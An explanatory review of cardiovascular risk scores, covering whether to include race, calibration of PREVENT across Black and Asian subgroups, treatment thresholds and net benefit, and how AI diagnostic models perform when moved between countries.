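*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* argues for keeping race. In its cohort, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had an event within three years. The researchers calculate that dropping race from their model would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about three percentage points. The gap between the groups is 15 points, so the model's other factors apparently account for most of it. The three-point estimate is also slightly too high, because the odds ratio of 1.12 for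 race can't change any risk by more than 2.8 points. If the researchers refitted the model without race, its other weights would probably make up part of the reduction.

Before they developed the equations, Khan and colleagues decided to leave race out. They regard race as a social category that stands in for people's experiences, including racism. They feared that doctors would treat a race term as a biological risk factor and assume that nothing could change the differences between groups. As evidence that these differences have social causes, they cite a long-running American cohort in which neighbourhood, socioeconomic, psychosocial and behavioural differences accounted for nearly all of Black participants' excess risk of diabetes.

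If the causes are social, ethnicity is a crude measure of them. Suppose that the smaller group's extra risk comes entirely from poverty, which affects a third of its members and gives them 1.9 times the usual hazard. The group's average hazard is then 1.3 times the majority's, so an ethnic term would give every member a risk of 12.8%. But the true risk is 18.1% for the poor members and 10% for the rest. A good measure of poverty would distinguish the poor members from the rest, and would also identify poor people in the majority.

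The deprivation index is a weak substitute for data on each patient's social circumstances, because it gives everyone in a zip code area the same value. Khan and colleagues call it a first step and say that most medical data sets lack good data of this kind. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding the index and both laboratory tests to PREVENT raised the C-index by only 0.004 in women and 0.005 in men.

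Race can also affect a score through one of its inputs. For years, the standard formulas for estimating kidney function from a blood test included a race coefficient. According to *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026), it artificially raised the estimates for people of African descent. Because higher estimates made their kidneys appear healthier than they were, a cardiovascular score that used those estimates would have predicted too low a risk. PREVENT uses a newer kidney function formula without the coefficient.

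### Evidence on Black Americans

In *Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested both designs on 559,241 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California. The participants were aged 40 to 75, 11% were Black, and none had diabetes or took statins at the start. The Pooled Cohort Equations predicted 1.80 to 2.18 times the observed risk, depending on the group, and PREVENT predicted 0.85 to 1.36 times. PREVENT also ranked Black adults by risk more accurately than the equations built specifically for them.

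Having a separate equation for Black Americans did not prevent the overestimate, because the same problem affected the equations for both races. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* reports that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated five-year risk among Black and white veterans of both sexes. Small samples may also have made the separate equations less reliable, since the developers had data on only 1,647 Black men to estimate the weights for that group.

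These results do not show that dropping race improved the predictions. PREVENT also uses newer data, includes kidney function and adjusts for deaths from other causes, and any of these could explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of race, researchers would have to fit the same equation to the same people with and without race. The PREVENT team writes in Medical Xpress that data and careful assessment drove its choice of variables, but the team had ruled out race in advance.

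The team did check how well the finished equations worked for Black participants. It fitted a calibration slope to the average risks of ten groups, obtained 1.11 (interval 0.79 to 1.24), and judged the calibration good. A slope above 1 suggests that the equations underestimate risk among people with high predictions.

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports similar slopes for Black (1.16) and white (1.18) patients at Sutter Health, a health system in Northern California, so leaving out race probably did not cause the error. For heart attacks and strokes alone, the slope was higher in Black patients (1.21) than in white patients (1.08), although the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly.

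In one primary-care population, moving from the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT cut the average predicted risk from 7.5% to 3.6%. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports some of the largest falls among Black patients, even with the deprivation index included. A large fall does not by itself show that the new estimates are too low, because the older equations overestimated risk about twofold at Kaiser Permanente.

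### Evidence on Asian Americans

Two Californian studies show how much risk varies within the category "Asian". The Sutter study followed 361,778 patients, 81,424 of them Asian, for about eight years on average. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 110,855 Asian adults and 7,716 Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders with white adults, among 542,848 Kaiser Permanente members followed for up to ten years from 2009.

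The table gives the results for all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure. The base version of PREVENT uses the standard risk factors, and the full version adds the laboratory tests and the deprivation index. The ratios are predicted-to-observed.

| Group | Slope, Sutter (base) | C-index, Kaiser (base) | Ratio, Kaiser (base) | Ratio, Kaiser (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.18 | 0.764 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
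| All Asian | 0.84 | 0.773 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.806 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Filipino | 0.77 | 0.760 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Japanese | 0.85 | 0.757 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Korean | 0.79 | 0.748 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| South Asian (Asian Indian at Sutter) | 0.99 | 0.761 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese | 0.86 | 0.738 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Other Southeast Asian | Not given | 0.755 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | Not given | 0.757 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

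At Kaiser Permanente, the base version overestimated risk by 39% in Korean adults and 29% in Chinese adults, but underestimated it by 14% in Pacific Islanders. For South Asians and other Southeast Asians, chance could explain the difference between predicted and observed risk. American statistics often combine Asians and Pacific Islanders, but after adjustment for age and sex, Pacific Islanders had a higher rate of cardiovascular disease than white adults, and Asians had a lower one.

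The Sutter slopes were below 1 in every Asian subgroup, though the slope for Asian Indians was almost exactly 1. The Sutter researchers interpret a slope of 1 as ideal calibration, but a slope near 1 only means that the error was about the same number of percentage points at low and high predictions. The predicted-to-observed ratios for the Asian subgroups ranged from 1.23 in Japanese patients to 1.54 in Chinese patients, so the equations overestimated Asian Indians' risk by at least 23%.

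Some of the overestimation at Sutter probably comes from how the researchers measured observed risk. They appear to have divided the number of events by the number of patients, without allowing for those who had less than ten years of follow-up. Chinese patients were followed for 8.4 years on average. Scaling their observed risk up to ten years would lower the ratio of predicted to observed risk from 1.54 to about 1.3, almost the same as at Kaiser Permanente. Au and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for incomplete follow-up, so their ratios are more reliable.

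A single correction for all Asian Americans would leave many of these errors in place. Dividing every Asian adult's predicted risk by 1.18 would make the average right, but the ratio of predicted to observed risk would still be about 1.18 for Koreans and would fall to 0.90 for Filipinos. The correction would turn a slight overestimate into an underestimate for Filipinos, who had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease of any Asian subgroup in the Kaiser study.

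Finer ethnic categories seem to contain information that the risk factors miss. At Sutter, Filipino and Mexican patients had similar ages, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and rates of diabetes. PREVENT predicted risk well for Mexican patients but overestimated it for Filipino patients. The difference could come from diet, income, migration or something else.

Adding deprivation and laboratory results did not remove the difference in calibration between groups either. The full version, which includes them, lowered predictions in every group by 14% to 25%. This nearly removed the large overestimates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese adults, but it turned slight overestimates for Filipinos, South Asians and other Southeast Asians into larger underestimates and worsened the underestimates for white adults and Pacific Islanders. Au and colleagues suggest that the extra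 factors improved calibration for Asian adults, but the ratio of predicted to observed risk for Asian adults was 1.4 times that for white adults in the base version and 1.5 times in the full version.

Au and colleagues also suggest that Asian adults had more missing laboratory results, but their table shows fewer. The long-term blood sugar result was missing for 70% of Asian adults and 76% of white adults, and the urine test result for 78% of Asian adults and 82% of white adults. The researchers added the tests and the deprivation index together, so the study cannot show what the index contributed by itself.

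### Ancestry outside the equation

The 2026 guideline leaves race out of the calculation but lets doctors consider ancestry afterwards. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) lists "higher risk ancestry", such as South Asian or Filipino, among the factors that may justify earlier or stronger treatment. It also notes that most of these factors have not yet been shown to improve PREVENT's predictions.

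The Kaiser results do not support an upward adjustment for South Asians or Filipinos when doctors use the base version. The ratios were 1.08 and 1.06 respectively, so the predictions were already about right or slightly high. The full version underestimated both groups' risk of all cardiovascular disease. However, the guideline bases treatment on the risk of heart attack and stroke alone, and the full version was well calibrated for that risk in most Asian subgroups.

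Khan and colleagues had expected PREVENT to underestimate risk in South Asians. Neither Californian study found that the base version did so. But both studies covered patients of large health systems, and three-quarters of Sutter's Asian Indian patients had one type of private insurance. South Asians who are poorer or have less access to care may have a higher risk than the equations predict.

### Separate models or one shared model?

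Larger data sets allow researchers to fit a separate model for each ethnic group. Allery, Pineda Moncusi and colleagues did this in *Mitigating health inequities with machine learning* (2026), using the English health records of 2,423,777 people who had had COVID-19 to predict the risk of a cardiovascular event within a year of infection. They compared 104 models for broad ethnic groups and 19 narrower ones with a model trained on everyone.

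The separate models generally ranked people about as well as the shared one and had a similar net benefit, a measure that weighs correctly identified patients against false alarms. The separate models were somewhat better calibrated, as expected when each group has its own baseline. Giving each group its own intercept in the shared model might have achieved much of the same gain with far fewer numbers to estimate.

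The separate models had an area under the curve about 2% higher for African patients and 6% higher for Arab patients, although the gain for Arab patients varied widely between models. The researchers also found risk factors specific to some groups, such as autoimmune liver disease in Bangladeshi patients and osteoporosis in Gypsies and Irish Travellers. With 51 candidate factors and many small groups, some of these links may be due to chance. The results also may not apply to ten-year risk in people who have not had COVID-19.

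*Cardiovascular Risk Estimation Based on Country-of-Birth- and Country-of-Residence-Specific Scores among Migrants* considers another approach, choosing a migrant's score by country of birth or country of residence. It covers 13,794 participants in Amsterdam's HELIUS study, including people of Dutch, Surinamese, Moroccan and Turkish origin. The share with a high predicted risk ranged from 0% on Globorisk to 13.0% on Framingham. It was largest among African and South Asian Surinamese participants and smallest among Moroccans.

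Researchers cannot tell from predictions alone which score is right, or how large an ethnic term in SCORE2 should be. They also need to know how many people in each group later had a heart attack or stroke. The Dutch, Surinamese, Moroccan and Turkish groups each have between 1,684 and 3,090 people. If 5% of each group had an event within ten years, there would be about 85 to 155 events per group, enough for a rough correction to the average risk but too few for a precise calibration curve.

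## What does miscalibration change for patients?

Doctors compare a patient's predicted risk with a treatment threshold, the predicted risk at which a guideline recommends a drug. An error changes the decision only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of that threshold. Suppose the threshold for a statin is 10%. A man with a true risk of 20% and a prediction of 30% receives the drug either way. A woman with a true risk of 8% and a prediction of 12% takes a statin that the guideline would not recommend at her true risk, and a woman with a true risk of 12% and a prediction of 8% misses one that it would.

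### What a statin achieves at different risks

*Risk treatment thresholds for initiating cardiovascular disease pharmacotherapy* (Nguyen, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence behind Australia's 2023 guideline. In trials of people with no history of vascular disease, lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L cut major vascular events by about 25%. The proportional reduction was at least as large in people at low risk as in people at high risk.

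A drug that cuts risk by a quarter helps people at high risk more than people at low risk. The patient in the first worked example had a predicted risk of 19% and a true risk of 5.9%. If a statin cut risk by a quarter over the whole ten years, it would lower a 19% risk by 4.75 percentage points, and doctors would prevent one event for every 21 such people they treated. At the true risk, the statin would lower risk by only about 1.5 points, and doctors would have to treat 68 people to prevent one event. Each person treated would have the same pills, blood tests and possible side effects at either level of risk.

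A threshold therefore limits this number needed to treat. The limit is 20 at a risk threshold of 20%, 40 at 10% and 80 at 5%.

Miscalibration changes the true risk at which patients are treated, even though no one has decided to change it. In the Kailuan study, the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted 1.54 times men's observed risk. If that ratio held at every level of risk, a doctor who treated men with a predicted risk above 10% would be treating men whose true risk was above 6.5%. PREVENT predicted 0.77 times the observed risk, so the same rule would likewise leave out men with true risks of up to 13%.

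### Three versions of one score in urban India

Gupta, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2019), in *Cardiovascular risk prediction in India*, counted how many people recalibration moves across a threshold. They applied a Framingham equation that needs no cholesterol test to two surveys of city residents. The CARRS survey had usable data on 11,407 adults in Chennai, Delhi and Karachi (Pakistan), and the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) survey had data on 2,401 adults in Delhi.

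The researchers calculated everyone's risk in three ways, always with the same weights. The first was the original equation. The other two shared a new baseline survival, which they estimated from India's national death rates by assuming two non-fatal events for every death. One used the average risk factors in CARRS, and the other used those in the ICMR survey. The table gives the share of people with a ten-year risk above 30%, the level at which 2007 World Health Organization guidance recommended a statin.

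| Participants | Original Framingham | Recalibrated with CARRS averages | Recalibrated with ICMR averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARRS women | 3.5% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| CARRS men | 13.3% | 21.0% | 13.6% |
| ICMR women | 5.6% | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| ICMR men | 16.3% | 24.2% | 16.5% |

These figures come from the abstract and differ slightly from the paper's detailed results. For example, the detailed results give 12.1% instead of 13.3% for CARRS men on the original equation.

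Each recalibration at least doubled the number of women who qualified for a statin. One raised the number of men who qualified by half, and the other hardly changed it. A woman whose risk is 30% on the CARRS version has a risk of about 11% on the original equation. Doctors would have to treat 13 such women with a statin to prevent one event if the CARRS figure is right, and 36 if the original figure is right.

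Part of the gap between the two recalibrations comes from the method. Men in CARRS were 43 years old on average, compared with 47 in the ICMR survey, but the researchers gave the average man in each survey the same national event rate. The younger CARRS group should have been given a lower rate. Because it was not, the CARRS version assigns every man a hazard nearly 50% higher than the ICMR version does.

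Both recalibrations may also overestimate risk. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the national death rates include people who already had cardiovascular disease. They also used the whole population's event-free share as the baseline survival of an average person, an error that raises every prediction. They had no record of later heart attacks and strokes, so they could not tell which of the three versions was most accurate.

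### Net benefit

Counting how many people a score selects does not show whether it selects them well. Net benefit combines the people a score rightly selects and those it selects needlessly in one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, t is the threshold, TP (true positives) is the number above the threshold who would have an event without treatment, and FP (false positives) is the number above it who would not. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10% this weight is one-ninth, because a doctor who treats at a risk of exactly 10% accepts treating nine people who would have stayed well for each one who would have had an event.

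This example uses two invented populations of 1,000 people each and a threshold of 10%. In the low-risk population, 600 people have a true risk of 2%, 300 have 6% and 100 have 15%. In the high-risk population, 200 have a true risk of 5%, 500 have 14% and 300 have 30%.

| Population and policy | People treated | Of these, would have an event | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk: treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
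| Low-risk: treat everyone | 1,000 | 45 | −61.1 |
| Low-risk: accurate score | 100 | 15 | 5.6 |
| Low-risk: score that doubles every risk | 400 | 33 | −7.8 |
| High-risk: treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-risk: treat everyone | 1,000 | 170 | 77.8 |
| High-risk: accurate score | 800 | 160 | 88.9 |
| High-risk: score that halves every risk | 300 | 90 | 66.7 |

The miscalibrated scores rank people perfectly, but in the low-risk population doctors would do better to treat no one than to use a score that doubles every risk. In the high-risk population they would do better to treat everyone than to use a score that halves every risk.

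*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a test for each failure. A score beats treating no one only if the event rate among the people it selects is above the threshold. In the low-risk example, 33 of the 400 people selected would have an event, or 8.3%, which is below 10%. A score beats treating everyone only if the event rate among the people it leaves out is below the threshold. In the high-risk example, 80 of the 700 people left out would have an event, or 11.4%, which is above 10%. Overestimation is therefore most likely to do harm where the threshold is above the average risk, and underestimation is most likely to do harm where the threshold is below the average risk.

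The size of an error matters less than whether it moves a patient across the treatment threshold. A score that raised every risk in the low-risk population by half would give the three groups risks of 3%, 9% and 22.5%, but doctors would treat the same 100 people as with an accurate score. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that net benefit is most sensitive to errors in risks close to the threshold.

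Some researchers have called miscalibration "clinically harmful" only if it makes a score worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues consider this definition too lenient in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, because a score can do better than both policies and still do much less good than it would after recalibration.

### Decision curves from real cohorts

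A decision curve plots a score's net benefit at every plausible threshold, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Li and colleagues drew these curves for the Kailuan participants held back for testing, with thresholds up to 20% for men and 15% for women. Recalibration raised the net benefit of the Pooled Cohort Equations in men and of China-PAR in women, the two cases in which the original scores had overestimated risk most. It made no significant difference to PREVENT in either sex, although PREVENT had underestimated men's risk by 23%. Based on Hoessly's account, this may be because only 6.2% of the men had an event, so most of the thresholds were above the average risk, where overestimation lowers net benefit more than underestimation does.

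Zhang and colleagues compared K-CVD with two other scores in a Chinese survey, but their decision curves are less reliable. They report that all three scores had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 5% and above, and attribute this to the thresholds exceeding the cohort's event rate of 1.2%. That would explain a negative net benefit from treating everyone, but a score that picks out a higher-risk group can still have a positive net benefit at such thresholds. In the low-risk example above, the accurate score has a positive net benefit at a threshold more than twice the average risk.

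Their own results also contradict the claim for K-CVD. The 412 people with a predicted risk of 5% or more had an event rate of 8.8%, so by Hoessly's test the net benefit at 5% must be positive. The paper's estimate that doctors would need to treat about 12 of these people to avoid one event assumes a drug that lowers their risk to that of the lowest-risk group. With a drug that cuts risk by a quarter, the number is about 45.

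### When the score and the threshold change together

The United States changed its score and its threshold at the same time. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on 6,098 participants in MESA. The old score, the Pooled Cohort Equations, predicted 1.6 to 2 times the observed risk, depending on the risk category, while the new score, PREVENT, predicted 0.87 to 1.23 times. The two scores ranked people about equally well, with C-indices of 0.730 and 0.727.

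The share of participants with a statin recommendation was 55.2% using the old equations with a 7.5% threshold, and 50.4% using PREVENT with a 5% threshold. The drop was small because the lower threshold offset most of the effect of PREVENT's lower risk predictions. Only 21.8% of participants had a predicted risk of 10% or more on PREVENT.

The new rule removed the statin recommendation for 506 people, of whom 25 (4.9%) had an event within ten years. It added a recommendation for 215 others, of whom 12 (5.6%) had an event. The two groups had almost the same risk, so the new rule was hardly better at choosing whom to treat. If a statin prevents a quarter of events, treating the 506 people would have prevented about six events.

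A threshold should apply to a patient's risk without treatment, but studies disagree about how well the scores estimate that risk. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, a study of a large American cohort, found that PREVENT underestimated risk in people who took no statins, while the Pooled Cohort Equations were nearly accurate except in the highest tenth of predicted risk. In MESA, however, DeFilippis and colleagues had found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk even more in untreated people. Both comparisons are confounded because untreated people differ from treated people in other ways.

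### One threshold does not suit every country

Even with a perfectly accurate score, countries have good reasons to choose different treatment thresholds. Suppose a statin and its check-ups cost $20 a year, or $200 over ten years, and prevent a quarter of cardiovascular events. Treating people at 10% risk then costs a health service $8,000 per event avoided, and treating people at 20% risk costs $4,000. A service that can afford only $4,000 per event should set its threshold at 20%. If the price halves, the service can lower its threshold to 10%.

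The cost of using a treatment threshold also depends on how many people are above it. WHO's *HEARTS technical package for cardiovascular disease management in primary health care* (2020) compares Uganda, where fewer than 5% of people have a risk of 10% or more, with Egypt, where about half do. A patient at 10% risk gains equally from a statin in either country, but Egypt would have to pay to treat about ten times as large a share of its people. Countries in SCORE2 Asia-Pacific's very-high-risk region would have to pay to treat most of their middle-aged population.

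Age also complicates the choice of threshold. Ten-year risk rises so steeply with age that a single threshold selects mostly older people, although a younger person has more years to gain. In an Australian modelling study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, benefits outweighed harms once ten-year risk reached 11% for men in their forties and 17% for men aged 70 to 75.

The thresholds below come from their review, except the WHO and US ones. The thresholds are only roughly comparable because they are based on different scores, which count different events.

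| Guideline | Risk at which it recommends drug treatment |
|---|---|
| WHO (2020) | 20% over ten years |
| England and Wales | 10% over ten years |
| Scotland | 20% over ten years |
| Europe (2021) | 7.5% under age 50, 10% from 50 to 69, 15% from 70 |
| New Zealand | 15% over five years |
| Australia (2023) | 10% over five years |
| United States (2026) | 5% over ten years |

England and Scotland have similar populations and use the same statin, so the gap between 10% and 20% reflects policy more than biology.

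WHO lets countries set their own thresholds according to their resources and the distribution of risk. It also advises doctors to consider drugs for some people whatever their score, including those with diabetes or very high cholesterol. In Europe, a 2025 update replaced SCORE, which predicted only deaths, with SCORE2. According to the European Atherosclerosis Society's *SCORE2 & SCORE2-OP*, the risk thresholds also changed, which was necessary because SCORE2 includes non-fatal events.

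The American threshold is based on trials. Guideline Central reports that in people without cardiovascular disease, statins did more good than harm at ten-year event rates of 3% or more. Because these are observed rates, a doctor can apply the threshold only with a well-calibrated score.

Khan and Eaton explain that, under the American guideline, doctors can also reasonably offer a statin to people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more American adults are eligible for statins than under the previous guideline, mostly because of this rule. The MESA study found a small fall in eligibility because it counted only ten-year risk. Thirty-year predictions are also harder to check, because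 researchers can compare them only with the outcomes of people who joined a study decades ago.

### Does better calibration improve patients' health?

The trials that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed show that statins and blood-pressure drugs prevent cardiovascular events at every level of risk. The trials tested drugs, not scores, so they cannot show that patients do better when their doctors use a well-calibrated score. The argument that patients do better rests on calculations like those above, which assume that doctors follow the threshold and patients take the pills. Gupta and colleagues note that doctors often don't use risk scores.

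A trial that compared scores directly would also need to record the side effects, expense and inconvenience of treatment. In the low-risk example, the accurate score leads doctors to treat 100 people and avoid about four events, while the score that doubles every risk leads them to treat 400 and avoid about eight. Counting only heart attacks and strokes would make the worse score look better, because it would leave out the burden on the extra 300 people who take a drug for little benefit. Nguyen and colleagues found that the existing studies did not report harms fully.

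Underestimation would be easier to detect. In the high-risk example, doctors using the accurate score prevent 40 events per 1,000 people, while doctors using the score that halves every risk prevent only about 22. Recalibration is therefore most likely to prevent heart attacks and strokes in populations where scores underestimate risk, as QRISK2 did for South Asian women in SABRE. Where scores overestimate risk, as the Framingham equations did in East Asia, recalibration would mainly spare people unnecessary treatment.

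## Do AI models fail in the same way when moved between societies?

AI models fail in some of the same ways. In a new country, many still rank patients fairly well but misstate how high the risk is, as the Framingham equations did. They also have failures of their own, because they may depend on thousands of medical codes or on raw electrocardiograms, whereas a risk score uses a few measurements that mean much the same everywhere. An AI model's accuracy can therefore change with a hospital's equipment or record-keeping.

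Few researchers check whether AI models predict the right level of risk, so the evidence on this is thin. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* reviews 20 studies, of which three reported calibration. An older review, *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, found 486 AI models published up to July 2021. Nobody had independently validated any of them, and none of the 114 data sets behind them came from Africa. Researchers have since tested several models far from where developers trained them.

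### Rankings before and after the move

Delphi-2M is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It treats a person's medical history as a sequence of diagnosis codes and calculates the rate at which each of more than 1,000 diseases will appear next. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants. They then applied it without adjustment to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, using records up to the start of 2016 to predict new diagnoses in 2017.

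Other researchers moved models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a Korean model that estimates the probability of a heart attack, unchanged, to 12,630 emergency patients in two European cohorts (*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*). Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) applied a New York model to 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital (*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*). The New York model estimates the chance that an ultrasound scan of the heart would show a structural problem, such as a faulty valve or thickened muscle.

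A second Korean model detects weak pumping of the left ventricle, which often precedes heart failure. UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026) describes a test of the model in Kenya, where nearly 6,000 patients at eight health facilities had an ECG and 1,444 of them also had an ultrasound scan. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is read like the C-index.

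| Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUC at home | AUC after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M, average over diseases | Britain | Denmark | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Heart attack from an ECG | Korea | Two European cohorts | 0.91 | 0.79 and 0.84 |
| Structural heart disease from an ECG | New York | Boston | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Weak left ventricle from an ECG | Korea | Kenya | 0.973 | 0.96 |

Three of the four models kept nearly all their ability to rank people by risk, as have some simpler models. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* tested risk scores for 13 diseases, built from medical records in Finland, Estonia and Britain, and the Estonian and British scores worked in other countries' data. The heart-attack model lost much more of its ranking ability than the Framingham equations did in Liu's study of Chinese men.

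The Kenyan result is a success for a country where few clinics can offer ultrasound. The model identified 95.6% of people with a weak ventricle and correctly cleared 79.4% of those without one. The result might look better than it is because the company that makes the model supplied it for the study, and the accuracy figures cover only the people who were scanned. If clinicians were more likely to scan patients with a positive ECG result, the true sensitivity would be lower.

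A good AUC did not guarantee that the developers' threshold still worked. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write in *Reply* that the Korean model's ranking carried over to Kenya but its threshold of 9.7 did not, and they recommend using local data to set the threshold.

*Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious case. The researchers tested an American model on 1,820 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States. Its AUC was 0.865, but at the preset threshold it detected only 46.1% of the women with a weak ventricle. The low detection rate may be due more to age than to country, since the patients used to develop the model were 61.5 years old on average and the women's median age was 31. A later version, whose training data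 included about 38,000 women aged 18 to 49, detected 64.1%.

### Changed disease frequency

When a disease is more or less common in the new place, an AI model has the same problem as a Framingham equation with the wrong baseline survival. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* reports that an AI model for predicting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, substantially overestimated risk in a low-risk group. Replacing the model's baseline hazard with the group's own greatly improved the predictions.

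The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the condition is. About 14% of the scanned Kenyans had a weak ventricle, so at the sensitivity and specificity measured there, 43% of people with a positive result had the condition. Among the healthy Korean adults whom Lee and colleagues screened, 0.054% had a weak ventricle. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one positive result in 400 would be correct in that group.

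Populations that differ in how common a disease is usually differ in other ways too. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* reports a test of an American model for chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women at a Chinese hospital. Of these women, 17.1% had the disease, compared with 9.8% in the American data. The model predicted only 36% of the actual number of cases, and its AUC was 0.693.

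The paper attributes the failure mainly to using a community model on hospital patients, who are sicker. But the prevalence was only 1.7 times as high in the Chinese hospital, and multiplying every prediction by 1.7 would still have left the total at 63% of the true number. The model's average prediction for the Chinese women was about 6%, lower than the American average, so it must also have scored them as healthier than Americans. This could be because it relies heavily on smoking, which is uncommon among older Chinese women.

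The consequence for patients is the same as in the high-risk example in the previous section. At a threshold of 9.8%, the model identified 36.9% of the women with lung disease. Its net benefit was 52 per 1,000, compared with 81 per 1,000 for sending every woman for tests, so the hospital would have done better to test them all than to use the model.

More complex models also made these errors. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* describes models trained on Vietnamese children with dengue fever to predict which would go into shock. In Thailand the AUC was on average 11% lower than in Vietnam. An ordinary regression equation reached an AUC of 0.677 and a neural network 0.690, and both underestimated risk.

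The paper describes the regression's calibration as more stable than the network's, but the regression's predictions were far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.531 compared with the network's 0.912. The regression was closer only in matching the average level of risk.

*Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) studied childhood anaemia in 16 populations and found that accuracy varied more between countries than between types of model. The Diverse Populations Collaborative Group had found the same for equations that predict coronary death.

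The New York model gave the Boston patients an average probability of 38.8% for fluid around the heart, but only 0.6% of them had it. For a narrowed aortic valve, the average probability was 40.4%, and 5.1% had one. Otabor and colleagues found the same inflated probabilities when they ran the model on its own New York test data, so a change in disease frequency doesn't explain the error.

The probable cause is the training method. Developers often give rare conditions more weight during training so that the model does not ignore them, and this inflates the probabilities unless someone corrects them afterwards. Otabor and colleagues removed most of the error using the published training prevalences and no Boston outcomes, which fits that explanation. The ranking was unaffected, and the model's probability of having any of the conditions was about right (44.4% against 47.2%). The Framingham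 equations were accurate in Framingham, but a doctor who moves an AI model cannot assume that it was accurate where it was developed.

### Changed inputs

Doctors enter blood pressure into a risk score, and a reading of 146 is the same measurement in Delhi and Boston. The closest example of a change in a risk score's inputs is the WHO chart for clinics without a laboratory, whose developers changed the inputs deliberately. AI models often lose inputs without anyone planning for it.

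Delphi-2M uses body mass index, smoking and alcohol, but the Danish registers contain none of them, so Shmatko and colleagues treated all three as absent. They also had to convert Danish diagnoses made before 1995 from an older coding system. The New York model takes seven numbers alongside the ECG trace. The Boston records lacked one of these, the atrial rate, so it was set to zero for every patient. Both models still ranked people nearly as well as they had where they were developed.

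Medical codes are a particular obstacle because health systems may record the same illness under different codes, and a conventional model treats an unfamiliar code as meaningless. In *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using a language model to represent each code by the meaning of its description, so codes for similar illnesses have similar representations. They trained their model, GRASP, on UK Biobank and tested it in Finland and at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, on 21 diseases and on deaths. Its average gain in C-index was 83% larger in Finland, and 35% larger at Mount Sinai, than that of comparable models without the language model. These percentages compare gains that may themselves be small. GRASP addresses ranking, and *Semantic models improve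 EHR risk transfer* notes that it still needs recalibration in a new population.

The performance of a model that reads images can depend on the camera, the room and the person taking the picture. Google trained its system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina mainly on images from the United States and India. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often photographed patients in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients whose images it rejected faced a trip to a specialist, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong.

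The system later did well in Thailand. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and both wrongly flagged about 5% of other patients. The disease looked the same in Thai eyes, and the earlier trouble had come from lighting, internet connections and the clinic's routine, which a test on stored images could not have revealed.

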